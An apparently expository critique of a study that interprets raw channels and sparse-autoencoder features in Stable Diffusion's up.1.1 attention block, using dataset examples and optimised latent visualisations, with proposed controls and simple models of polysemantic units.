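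That one prompt is also weak evidence of the channel's meaning, because the same prompt illustrates SAE feature 14, which they label "cables". The example for channel 25 is a picture of cats, also in Pointillism. Of the six units for which they print a prompt, three have one in Pointillism, out of 50 styles. This may be an accident of which examples they printed, or dots of pure colour may drive many units in this layer to high values. This would be easy to check because every object in the collection appears in every style. One could average channel 25's values for each pairing of object and style and arrange the averages in a table with a row per object and a column per style. If the channel responds to animals, the animal rows will be high in every column, whereas if it responds to Pointillism, the Pointillism column will be high in every row.

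### Is "animal" one concept or several?

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the examples of their raw channels as varied and "consistent with these raw channels being polysemantic". The examples for channel 25 are weak evidence of this, because dogs, cats and bears are about as closely related as any three items in a collection of 20 could be. They all have fur, paws, dark noses and forward-facing eyes. The obvious hypothesis is that channel 25 is monosemantic but broad, and represents furry animals or some part of them.

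Broad units are not unusual in this network. When Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on pet photographs, features from the U-Net's narrowest layer responded to animals of different breeds in a similar position in the frame, while features from a later layer responded to single breeds. Responding to both Samoyeds and Keeshonds does not by itself make a feature in the narrowest layer polysemantic.

The preference for animals is probably not a fluke. If half of the 20 classes were animals, ten images drawn independently would all show animals only about one time in a thousand. Images that share a prompt are not independent, so the real chance is higher. It is still unclear whether the channel responds to one thing about animals or to several.

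Existing methods could provide several kinds of evidence to decide this. Heatmaps would show whether the channel fires on the same part of each animal. If it fires on eyes in every picture, it is an eye channel. If it fires only on the noses of dogs and the paws of cats, the case for a mixture is much stronger. Pictures from outside the collection would separate the properties that furry animals share. For example, a fur coat has the texture without the face, and a frog has the eyes without the fur. A channel for animals in general should also place horses in the middle of the ranking or higher, so if horses scored no higher than towers, "animal" would be the wrong description. Researchers could also compare which upstream channels produce the responses to cats and to dogs, as Hesse and colleagues did for digital clocks and cauliflower in an image classifier.

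The way the cases were selected further limits what they can show. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned their method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features, and give these as the scope of the study. Channel 1214 is far outside that range, as are five of the six SAE features they present as successes, which are numbered between 9984 and 10538. They call the two raw channels representative but don't state how they chose them. Channel 25 is among the first 30, but it was one of six channels they kept for most of the tuning because their starting images looked the most promising, so it is not an independent test of the tuned method.

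This means we can't use the two channels to estimate how common polysemanticity is among the layer's 1,280, though it doesn't show that they were chosen unfairly. We could estimate it from a random sample. If 30 randomly drawn channels all turned out to be mixed, for example, we could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the layer's channels are mixed.

### Varied images that share only a layout

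Szokalski and Modrzejewski interpret SAE feature 9984 as monosemantic because its dataset examples share a composition that runs diagonally from the top left to the bottom right. The examples have no object or texture in common, so the feature would count as polysemantic by the standard applied to the raw channels. If the interpretation is right, variety among a channel's top images is not enough to show that the channel is polysemantic.

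In their results, they write that the examples "clearly share" the diagonal, but a little later that the examples alone do not clearly reveal it. They go further in their conclusion, stating that no shared concept is legible by inspection. These statements are compatible if the diagonal is hard to notice but easy to see after a hint, which here came from the optimised images. This is a reasonable way to arrive at a hypothesis but a poor way to confirm it, since people who are looking for diagonals will find some in most pictures. A better check would mix the top images with random ones from the collection, hide which is which, and have people or a program measure the main direction of each. If the feature represents diagonals, the main direction should be diagonal more often in the top images than in the random ones.

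Comparing feature 9984 with channel 25 weakens the claim that SAE features are clean and raw channels are not. Feature 9984 is given an abstract description that covers all its examples, while channel 25 is not given the more obvious description available for it, "furry animal". The two may still differ in the way Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest, but the evidence for a difference comes from the optimised images, not the dataset examples.

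### How a ranking can mislead

A ranking includes only images from the collection, so a channel that responds to both fur and rusty metal will look monosemantic if the collection has no images of rusty metal. UnlearnCanvas has 20 kinds of object, far fewer than Stable Diffusion can draw. Fine-tuning on those objects may also have changed the channels, so results for the fine-tuned model may not hold for the original.

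Kim and colleagues give an example of how much the image collection can matter. On pet photographs, the features of the narrowest layer looked coarse and those of the later layer, up_ft1, looked specific to breeds. The order was reversed on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, where features of the narrowest layer separated sailing ships from elephants and those of up_ft1 grouped images that were sketches or had white backgrounds. They trained a new SAE for each collection, so the features themselves also differed. Raw channels need no such training and stay the same across collections, but their top images still depend on the collection.

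The top of the ranking also hides weaker responses. Suppose a channel averages 4 on images of fur and 3 on images of brickwork, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the collection has 4,000 images of each. The 20 highest values will start at around 5.3. The chance that any brickwork image reaches that value is about 1%, so the researcher will see 20 images of fur and conclude that the channel is monosemantic. Yet the channel responds to brickwork three-quarters as strongly as to fur, and a later layer still receives that response. Looking at images from the whole range of values guards against this mistake. For raw channels, the range has to include the most negative values, which is where water would appear in the earlier two-channel example.

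Even a clear pattern among the inputs that most activate a channel can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated each of the 768 coordinates of a language model's final layer. The coordinates, which they call neurons, are channels in the sense used here. In a set of questions from Quora, the top sentences for channel 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set drawn from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters pulling out documents and business cards. Each set suggested a clear but different meaning for the channel.

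To see how general this was, they labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets labelled | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a channel | 25 | 80% |
| Top-ranked for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Across four collections of sentences, each channel had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the layer's geometry. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the furthest points in almost any direction tend to come from one neighbourhood and resemble each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the collection changes which neighbourhood those points come from.

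If similar image patches also have similar vectors, the illusion affects diffusion channels in two ways. First, a pattern in a channel's top images is no evidence that the channel is special, because a random direction in the same layer may produce an equally good pattern. Studies of raw channels should therefore include random directions for comparison, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski's study does not. Second, a channel can appear to have one meaning in a single narrow collection of images when a second collection would reveal another. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections. A varied collection also helps, according to *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), another study of language models, but the illusion can persist if all the top examples come from one part of that collection.

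### Reading a channel at a stated time-step

Diffusion channels present a difficulty that classifiers do not, because the amount of noise in their input changes during generation. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, the latent at time-step 61 is the clean latent multiplied by about 0.97 plus noise multiplied by 0.24. At time-step 421, the factors are about 0.63 and 0.78. Channel 25 has peaks at both time-steps, but noise would mostly hide at time-step 421 the fine fur that is visible at time-step 61.

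Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the first, middle and last steps of generation to examine how the content of three attention blocks develops. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, the SAE features already predicted where objects would appear in the finished picture, with an overlap of about 0.26 between predicted and actual outlines. By the middle step the layout had largely settled, and later changes were refinements. In one picture, the region assigned to "church" included the doors and windows at the middle step but not at the last, presumably because more specific features had taken those over. Adding the directions of style features during generation rearranged the composition in the early stage, changed the style in the middle, and altered only fine texture at the end.

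They also measured how closely related the object names attached to each feature were. This score rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 and then 0.664, which suggests that features become somewhat purer as the picture takes shape. The change is small compared with the variation between features (standard deviation about 0.17). Cywiński and Deja found a related trend using a single SAE for all time-steps. A simple classifier identified the object from the SAE features more accurately as denoising went on.

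Tinaz and colleagues used a different SAE at each stage, so their results show that the block's content changes, but not that any single feature changes its role. A raw channel is the same coordinate throughout, and it could well respond to an object's placement early on and to fur at the end. If images from all time-steps were ranked together, the top ones would then mix large objects on the left with close-ups of cats, and the channel would look polysemantic even though it had one meaning at each time-step. Szokalski and Modrzejewski avoid pooling by treating each peak separately, although they describe channel 25's examples for all three peaks together.

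Dataset examples also mean something different at early time-steps. When the input is nearly all noise, it contains no cat for a channel to respond to. The channel may instead be responding to the prompt or to a chance pattern in the noise. The finished image shows what the activation led to or accompanied. Tinaz and colleagues describe top examples as evidence of correlation only.

Finding the same kind of example at several time-steps is only partly independent confirmation. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded a middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at intervals of about 200 time-steps. A linear function of the activations at one recorded time-step explained 67% of the variance at the next. Two of channel 25's peaks, at 301 and 421, are only 120 time-steps apart. If up.1.1 behaves like the middle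 block, much of what the channel does at the earlier stage of denoising carries over to the later one, so finding animals at both peaks is not much stronger evidence than finding them at one.

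## What images optimised to excite a channel show

Dataset examples can only show what the dataset contains. Researchers can instead create an optimised visualisation by building an image from scratch and changing it step by step until it excites the channel as strongly as possible. Szokalski and Modrzejewski developed a version called latent visualization by optimization (LVO) for Stable Diffusion's attention channels. It produced clear images for several SAE features and mostly muddled ones for raw channels. They attribute the muddled images to polysemanticity, but these could have other causes, and the images they present for two channels don't show a mixture of unrelated concepts.

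### Gradient ascent on an image

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit its inputs. Gradient ascent on an image leaves the weights alone and changes the input. A program measures the unit's activation $a(x)$ for the current image $x$, computes how much a small change to each number in the image would raise it, and moves all the numbers slightly in the helpful direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

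The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The problem is generally non-convex (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025), so the activation can have many separate peaks, and the program may reach any of them depending on where it starts.

A channel has a value at every image position, so researchers must choose which values to raise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish between exciting a channel at one position and exciting it everywhere. They mostly excited channels everywhere, which favours images that repeat the same pattern across the whole frame.

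They think the main advantage of optimised images over dataset examples is that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. Suppose a channel responds to fur, and every furry animal in the collection has eyes. The dataset examples will all have eyes, but gradient ascent should add eyes only if they raise the activation. Optimised images can still show associations the network has learned, however. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) optimised images for the "dumbbell" class of an image classifier and got dumbbells with arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

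Plain gradient ascent usually fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in real pictures. Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why, but part of the cause is that some common network operations leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which are penalties or restrictions that favour natural-looking images. Weak regularisers leave some of these patterns in, while strong ones give realistic pictures but make it unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the regulariser.

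An image optimised to excite a polysemantic channel is also unlikely to show its concepts separately. In the earlier two-channel example, fur and brickwork each raised the second channel by 0.5 and water lowered it by 1. Following that channel's gradient pushes the image towards more fur, more brickwork and less water at once. We should expect a blend of fur and bricks, or a picture of whichever was easier to add to the starting image.

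### Adapting the method to a diffusion model

LVO optimises the latent instead of the pixels, and the decoder then turns the finished latent into a picture. Optimising pixels would mean sending the gradient back through the autoencoder as well. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found this roughly ten times slower, and it adds its own checkerboard patterns. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, describes an earlier way of searching a smaller space, in which researchers optimised the input of a separate image generator and obtained much better pictures of what excites a classifier's neurons. A Stable Diffusion latent constrains the result less than such a generator does, because most combinations of its 16,384 numbers don't decode to anything recognisable.

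The U-Net also expects a certain amount of noise at each time-step. If it received a clean latent at time-step 301, the input would contradict the time-step. LVO therefore adds the right amount of noise before each pass through the network:

$$z_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

Training uses the same formula, but with a real picture's latent in place of the optimised latent $z$. At time-step 301, one of channel 25's peaks, the two factors are about 0.77 and 0.64. The program draws new noise $\epsilon$ at every step, so the latent has to excite the unit under many noise patterns.

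The ascent does not start from random numbers. The diffusion model first generates a picture while the program steers it towards the target, by adding a multiple of the unit's direction $d_i$ to the layer's activations $F_t$:

$$F_t \leftarrow F_t + \lambda_{i,t}\, d_i, \qquad \lambda_{i,t} = \gamma \cdot \max_{x} f_{i,t}(x)$$

Here $f_{i,t}(x)$ is the unit's activation on input $x$ at time-step $t$, the maximum runs over a set of recorded activations, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength. For an SAE feature, $d_i$ is the feature's learned direction. For a raw channel, the program changes only that channel. The program steers only at time-steps where the unit is active. The formula adapts one that Cywiński and Deja used for the opposite purpose, to suppress features. Gradient ascent then starts from the latent of the steered picture.

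Four of LVO's regularisers come from earlier work on image classifiers. The program shifts, rotates and rescales the latent by small random amounts before each pass, so that patterns that depend on an exact arrangement gain little. It weakens fine detail in the gradient and can also blur the gradient, with the blur decreasing over the course of optimisation. A total variation penalty discourages differences between neighbouring positions.

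Two further penalties deal with a problem specific to latents. Most values in a normal latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder produces oversaturated pictures when they stray outside. The range penalty applies only to values beyond those limits, and the moment penalty compares the whole latent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$R_{\text{range}}(z) = \text{mean}\left(\text{ReLU}(|z|-3)^2\right)$$

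$$R_{\text{moment}}(z) = |\text{mean}(z)| + \left|\sqrt{\text{var}(z)}-1\right|$$

A latent with the same value of 0 everywhere has no range penalty but a moment penalty of 1, because its standard deviation is 0. The moment penalty thus discourages flat, featureless images as well as extreme ones. With all the penalties collected in $R(z)$, LVO looks for a latent that makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[a_t\!\left(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon\right)\right] - R(z)$$

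as large as possible. The ascent takes 100 steps, or about a minute per unit on one graphics processor.

A simpler version of the method worked on early convolutional layers of Stable Diffusion, where Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear geometric and colour patterns much like those that researchers had found in the early layers of image classifiers. The attention block up.1.1 is much deeper in the network, so the gradient has to pass through many more convolutions to reach the latent.

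### Finding settings that work

Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned one group of settings at a time and kept a change if the images looked better. The starting image mattered most. They compared steered and random starts for six raw channels and six SAE features, and all twelve produced only fine noise from a random start. From a steered start, channel 19 produced trees and hills, channel 22 a wood texture with a hollow in it, and channel 30 flowers. SAE features don't always need a steered start, since *SALVE* (2025), a study of image classifiers, optimised images for them from random noise, using penalties and random transformations similar to those in LVO.

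Raw channels and SAE features ended up with different settings:

| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength $\gamma$ | 50 | 500 |
| Total variation penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient smoothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moment penalty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Range penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Steering most SAE features had no effect until the strength reached 500 or more, while a strength of 1,000 turned the images for raw channels into noise or flat colour. Smoothing improved the images for raw channels but washed out those for SAE features.

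Running the ascent for 1,000 or 2,000 steps at the chosen learning rate brought the noise back. Olah and colleagues visualised a classifier with 2,560 steps at the same learning rate and did not have this problem. LVO's readable images therefore probably come from partway through the ascent, before it reaches images that excite the unit more but are less readable.

Adding noise to match the time-step made no consistent difference, though in theory it should matter. It improved the images for two of the six raw channels, worsened them for two, and did neither for the other two. It also improved the images for one SAE feature and worsened them for another. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore ran every later comparison both with and without noise and reported the better result for each unit. Channel 25's image looked better without noise. An image made without noise shows how the channel responds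 to a clean latent at time-step 301, an input it never receives during generation.

SAE feature 14 shows most clearly how much the regularisers can change a feature's image. With weak regularisation, the image was a muddy texture resembling a crowd. With stronger random transformations, a range penalty or a moment penalty, it became a set of cables, which also appear in the feature's dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski think the regularisers helped the ascent leave a poor local peak, which is plausible, but they also mention that regularisation may bring out other facets of a feature. For SAE feature 10, one level of the range penalty gave colourful abstract patterns and the next gave a reddish-brown mass in the centre. If we didn't know which setting to trust, we could take either image as the feature's meaning.

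### What the images look like

Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe four units in detail, each at its three activity peaks. They generated starting images from five fixed seeds, the numbers that determine the random noise a picture starts from.

| Unit | Optimised images | Steering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, mixed together | No recognisable structure |
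| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly-like shapes over unrelated backgrounds at time-step 1; noise that varies with the seed at 181 and 401 | A generic focal point |
| SAE feature 9984 | Delicate colourful strokes from top left to bottom right at all three peaks | Grey-beige strokes, or generic images with no consistent diagonal |
| SAE feature 10331 | A human figure at time-steps 381 and 621; plain images at 121 | Mostly uniform grey-blue |

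Four further SAE features gave cables (feature 14), roses, an inward perspective and waterfall foam.

These results support using LVO. Steering shows what later layers do with a feature, whereas gradient ascent works back from the unit to find inputs that excite it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski regard feature 9984 as the most striking success, because neither its dataset examples nor steering made the diagonal obvious.

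The poor steering results may be due more to the method used than to steering in general. If the formula is read literally, a strength of 50 adds fifty times the largest value recorded for a raw channel, which could easily push the layer into a state that later layers can't use. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) steered FLUX.1 by adding an SAE feature's direction in part of the image, and often got an effect that matched the feature's top dataset examples, but the prompt had to be related to the feature. A feature for anime style changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Steering at every denoising step also caused artefacts, so the published examples used steering at only the first five of seven steps.

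### Are animal parts a sign of mixing?

The collage-like images for channel 25 don't establish that it is polysemantic, because units with a single meaning can produce collages too. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) worked mainly with the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which represents one class by design. They report that earlier methods tended to repeat recognisable fragments without forming a whole, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, or eyes without faces. At each step, the gradient strengthens the ostriches already in the image and adds new pieces of ostrich elsewhere. The problem is worse for classes whose members vary in appearance. The "bell pepper" neuron, for example, responds to red, yellow and green peppers, and ordinary gradient ascent pushes the image towards all of them at once.

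The collage is therefore no evidence against the earlier reading of channel 25 as a monosemantic channel for furry animals. Olah and colleagues give a similar example from an image classifier. The optimised image for one neuron showed eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together while rewarding differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all shared the texture of fur. The neuron's dataset examples included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another neuron, the same technique produced cats, foxes and cars. This is much better evidence of polysemanticity, because cars share no part or texture with the animals that would explain the result.

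The five seeds in LVO give some variety, but the method does not optimise for differences between the images. Nguyen and colleagues obtained variety by sorting a unit's images into clusters of similar ones, averaging the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and starting a separate ascent from each average. For channel 25, one could start from separate averages of dog, cat and bear images. If all three turned into the same fur, the channel would probably be monosemantic. If the dog average produced noses and the cat average produced paws, the channel would more likely be polysemantic, though part of the difference could be left over from the starting images.

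Channel 25's dataset examples explain everything in its optimised images except the feathers, since none of the examples include birds. The channel may also respond to birds, but less strongly, which one could check by seeing where pictures of birds rank for it. The feathers could also be a by-product of the method. Channel 26 gave feather-like textures too, and other units may do the same in a model that had further training on a narrow range of objects.

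For channel 1214, the readable images all contain butterflies. The backgrounds differ, as we would expect if each seed supplied its own background and the ascent added a butterfly. On this evidence the channel looks monosemantic at time-step 1. The noise at the other two peaks is a sign that the ascent failed, not that the channel encodes a second concept, because every unit that Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested from a random start gave noise, including the SAE features they consider clean.

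### Adversarial maxima

Szokalski and Modrzejewski rule out one kind of failure. The optimised images excite both raw channels far more than ordinary pictures do, so the ascent has clearly raised the activation. They conclude that it is "finding adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions", meaning images that exploit the network without containing anything the channel normally detects. But the feature they present as their best example of a monosemantic one goes beyond its normal range by a similar factor:

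| Unit | Optimised activation | Normal activation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | 14.3 | 3–5 | 2.9–4.8 |
| Raw channel 1214 | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | 3.3–4.7 |
| SAE feature 9984, strongest peak | 10.6 | 3–4 | 2.7–3.5 |
| SAE feature 9984, other peaks | 7–8 | 3–4 | 1.8–2.7 |

The raw channels' ratios are somewhat higher, but they overlap with feature 9984's ratio at its strongest peak, and three units are too few to establish a difference. Szokalski and Modrzejewski use the fact that the raw channels exceed the normal range as part of their argument that the images are adversarial, but they cite the same kind of ratio for feature 9984 as a sign that it responds strongly to diagonals.

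An optimised image can push a channel's activation above the normal range without containing any adversarial pattern. Suppose a channel reaches 4 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere. Its average would be 1 for a photograph in which a dog fills a quarter of the frame and 4 for an image covered entirely in fur, a ratio like those in the table. This explanation works only if the reported activations are averages over the image, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski don't specify.

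Optimised inputs can also go beyond anything in the training data and still make sense. *Fluent dreaming for language models ai interpretability* describes a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds very strongly to "f.ex." and "i.e", and even more strongly to "example f.ie.", a phrase that probably never appeared in the training data. The odd phrase makes the neuron's role clearer. The paper's optimised prompts excited neurons more than the training text did, while being about as predictable to the model.

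A high activation doesn't guarantee a readable image either. *DiG-IN* (2023) used a diffusion model to draw pictures that excite neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, and compared them with images from an older method, which reached higher activations but consisted mostly of artificial patterns. Within LVO, human figures appeared for feature 10331 at activations of only 3.4 at one peak and 6.7 at another, well below the 11.7 of channel 1214.

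An adversarial image should look unrelated to what the channel normally detects, so the word "adversarial" fits channel 1214's noise reasonably well. It doesn't fit channel 25, whose optimised images and dataset examples both show animals. An adversarial maximum doesn't imply that a direction is polysemantic, because unrestrained gradient ascent leads to such maxima even for units that represent one thing.

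### What the starting image contributes

A steered start makes it hard to tell what gradient ascent added to the picture. The model generates the starting picture while the program forces the target unit's activation up, so the picture may already show the concept that the ascent is supposed to reveal. Steering also weakens the claim that LVO shows causes rather than effects, because the starting picture is itself an effect of the unit's activation.

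In work on image classifiers, the starting image can strongly influence the result. Mordvintsev and colleagues fed ordinary photographs to a network and amplified whatever a layer detected. Horizons filled with towers, rocks turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. They described the result as coming purely from the network only when they started from random noise. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) deliberately starts from natural images and reports that each one leads to a very different result, even when the final activation is similar.

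For LVO's starting image, Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose a steering strength high enough to produce a recognisable object, but low enough that the ascent would not merely reproduce it. They didn't always avoid this. Strong steering of SAE feature 27 gave a clear picture of flowers, and the feature's optimised image, from a weaker steered start, was a faded floral composition. At time-step 121, feature 10331 reached an activation of only 1.8, and the result still resembled the starting image.

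In other cases the ascent clearly added something. Steering channel 19 produced a bird, while its optimised images showed trees and hills. Feature 10331's steered images were mostly uniform grey-blue, so the human figures at its other two peaks must have taken shape during the ascent. The ascent is also long enough for the result to end up far from its start, because the optimiser typically changes each number in the latent by up to about 0.05 per step, which over 100 steps is enough to cross most of the latent's normal range.

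Szokalski and Modrzejewski give conflicting descriptions of the steered images for feature 9984. In their main text, they write that steering produced a more uniform pattern of grey-beige strokes. In an appendix, they write that the images have no consistent diagonal structure and look like generic pictures generated without a prompt. If the appendix is right, the ascent produced the diagonal, which is stronger evidence that the feature responds to it. Otherwise, the ascent may only have coloured and sharpened strokes that were already there.

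Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared steered starting pictures with random noise, but not with ordinary pictures that the model had generated without steering. Any smooth, picture-like start might therefore work. If so, starting every unit from the same unsteered pictures would keep the starting image from supplying the unit's concept. Another control would be to exchange the starts, for example by optimising feature 9984 from the steered image of feature 10331. This would show which concepts come from the ascent, because those would appear whichever image the unit started from. Running each of the twelve calibration units from all twelve starts would take 144 runs, or less than two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

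### Patterns that recur across units

During calibration, a house-like structure appeared for channel 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski rightly dismissed it because the same pattern appeared for unrelated channels when they used the same seed. Patterns that recur across features warrant the same caution.

Diagonals are one such pattern. Besides feature 9984, SAE feature 15 gave diagonal green strokes, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the cables of feature 14 as diagonal. They don't state whether the diagonals run in the same direction in all three. Several features might respond to diagonals, or LVO might tend to draw diagonals in this layer whatever the target. Feature 9984's strokes recur across seeds and time-steps, so they aren't an accident of one seed, but they could still reflect a general tendency of the method. Ruling that out would require measuring the main direction of the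 optimised images for a large random sample of features and checking whether 9984 stands out.

### Judging by eye

Szokalski and Modrzejewski evaluated all their images by eye, because there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is to people. They also chose the settings by eye. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the method's use in image classifiers, argues that such tuning makes the results exploratory. Researchers keep the changes that make images more intelligible, so intelligible final images can't confirm that the units themselves are intelligible. The essay compares this to adjusting a statistical analysis until the result becomes significant.

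The tuning also complicates the comparison between raw channels and SAE features. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute any difference in interpretability between the two to the SAE, but the steering strength, smoothing and penalties also differed. Giving each kind of unit the settings that suit it is fair for comparing two complete methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE.

The final settings also suited some units better than others. In tests on channel 25, images looked best with a steering strength of 100 and no range penalty, but the final settings for raw channels were a strength of 50 and a penalty of 0.5. In tests on feature 14, each final SAE setting was the best tested, tied for best, or made no clear difference. This may explain some of the contrast between channel 25's muddled images and the cables in feature 14's, though the preferences were often slight.

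Each unit has 30 images, from five seeds, three peaks and two noise settings, so some could resemble something by chance. If each meaningless image had a 5% chance of looking like something, and the images were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 79%. Reporting the better noise setting for each unit adds to this problem. The problem is greater for channel 1214, whose butterflies appear at only one peak, than for feature 9984, because chance resemblances would not produce the same diagonal strokes at all three peaks.

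The settings that Szokalski and Modrzejewski had tuned on other features also gave readable images for features 9984 and 10331, a modest success for the method. The limitations they list include having no quantitative evaluation and testing only one layer of one fine-tuned model. They add that individual features may still have several facets, and that the results for SAE features can be no better than the SAE itself.

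A blind rating would address much of this. Participants would describe what they see in a mixed set of images optimised for raw channels, SAE features and random directions, without knowing which is which. Researchers have run experiments with human participants on image classifiers, as in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), but the LVO study included no such test.

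## Tests of whether optimised images can be trusted

Researchers have tested optimised images much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on diffusion models. In experiments published between 2020 and 2023, optimised images helped people predict how a unit would respond, but photographs helped about as much or more. A classifier can also process optimised images quite differently from photographs. Even if the search works perfectly, the image that most activates a polysemantic unit may show a blend of its concepts, or only one of them.

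### The best image for a mixed unit

Treat an image as a vector, and let $p$ and $q$ be two unrelated patterns, represented by perpendicular vectors of length one. Suppose a unit responds at 0.7 to each pattern and adds its responses together:

$$a(x) = 0.7\,(p \cdot x) + 0.7\,(q \cdot x)$$

Raising an image's contrast would raise $a$ without changing what the image shows, so we should compare images of the same length. Pure $p$ scores 0.7, and so does pure $q$. The equal blend of length one is $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$, which contains each pattern at a strength of about 0.71, and it scores

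$$0.7 \times 0.71 + 0.7 \times 0.71 \approx 0.99$$

No other image of that length scores higher, because the blend points in the direction of the unit's weights. If $p$ is fur and $q$ is brickwork, the best image has the two superimposed, a mixture that no photograph contains.

The image that activates a unit most may not look like a blend of the patterns the unit responds to. If a unit responds at 0.9 to fur and 0.3 to brickwork, its best image has three times as much fur as brickwork, and a viewer could easily mistake the faint bricks for noise. If it responds at 0.25 to each of 16 patterns, an image with a quarter-strength copy of every pattern scores 1.0. That image would probably look like noise, even though it is the correct result of the search.

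LVO's moment penalty keeps the latent close to a fixed length, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski left it out of their final settings for raw channels. Without a limit on length, an image could contain both patterns at full strength and score 1.4, so mixing would raise the score even further. Placing the patterns side by side would not raise it, because a frame that is half fur and half brickwork averages 0.7, the same as fur alone. So if channel 25's images are collages of separate animal parts, blending would not explain them.

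Other units may respond to whichever pattern is stronger:

$$a(x) = \max\left(0.7\,(p \cdot x),\ 0.7\,(q \cdot x)\right)$$

The equal blend now scores only about 0.5, and the two pure patterns are separate peaks. If the starting image has slightly more fur than brickwork, adding a little brickwork does not change the score, so the gradient adds only fur. The run ends with an image of fur, and the unit looks monosemantic. If the unit responded at 0.8 to fur and 0.7 to brickwork, even a search that always found the highest peak would never show the brickwork.

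Nguyen and colleagues found signs of both problems in a single image classifier. They took pairs of photographs that showed the same class in different ways, made a series of blends between them, and started an ascent from each blend. For the "ostrich" output neuron, the resulting images showed either large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a grassy plain, but no hybrids. Some neurons in the hidden layers did produce hybrids, including one whose image seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated this neuron most strongly also included whales and sharks, so it may simply respond to things underwater. Two other methods of tracing what activated such neurons didn't settle whether the neurons were true mixtures.

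A block-output channel in Stable Diffusion sums contributions from the previous layer, as in the first formula. But the path from the latent to that layer is strongly non-linear, so optimised images for these channels could fail in either way.

### Searching for the missing concepts

The simplest remedy for separate peaks is to run the ascent from several starting images. If half of all random starts lead to one concept and half to another, five runs will miss one of them about 6% of the time. If only a tenth of starts lead to the second concept, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. LVO's five seeds probably reveal fewer concepts than five random starts would, because the program steers every starting picture towards the same unit.

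Different starting images can also lead to the same result. Nguyen and colleagues report that, for one hidden neuron, a starting image resembling a white photocopier and another resembling a truck both turned into a yellow dog. Starting images based on stuffed or cut-open peppers turned into whole peppers. They suggest that the neuron may ignore stuffing, or that whole peppers are so common in the training data that most starting images turn into them. Failing to find a second concept is therefore only weak evidence that the unit doesn't have one.

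Their remedy is to start from the averages of clustered photographs, which makes it more likely that each kind of image gets a run. For hidden neurons, however, the photographs are the 2% of a collection of 50,000 that excite the neuron most, so a concept that excites it less never supplies a starting point. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so the number of distinct images is not a count of the unit's concepts. For the bell pepper neuron, for example, the method produced separate images for peppers of different colours.

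Olah and colleagues used a diversity term to reward differences between optimised images. This term should work well for a unit that responds to the stronger of two patterns, such as fur and brickwork, because once one image shows fur, another can increase the reward by showing brickwork.

Optimising for a diverse set of images does little for the unit that adds its responses to fur and brickwork. Every image has to move away from the best blend, and the drop in activation depends only on how far it moves. Moving 45° in any direction lowers the activation by 29%. One direction leads to pure fur and the opposite one to pure brickwork, but thousands of others lead to the same blend combined with something the unit ignores. The objective doesn't favour the two directions that would separate the concepts. Running the ascent from several starts doesn't help either, since this unit has only one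 peak.

Separating the concepts blended in an optimised image requires splitting the unit before optimising. Hesse and colleagues note that visualisation methods were not designed to show several concepts at once. They split polysemantic channels in convolutional networks into several channels, each active for only one concept, which let them optimise an image for each. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) serve the same purpose. If an SAE feature responds only to $p$, the image that activates it most shows only $p$. If the split leaves concepts mixed, the optimised images will still mix them, and each new channel or feature may still have several local maxima.

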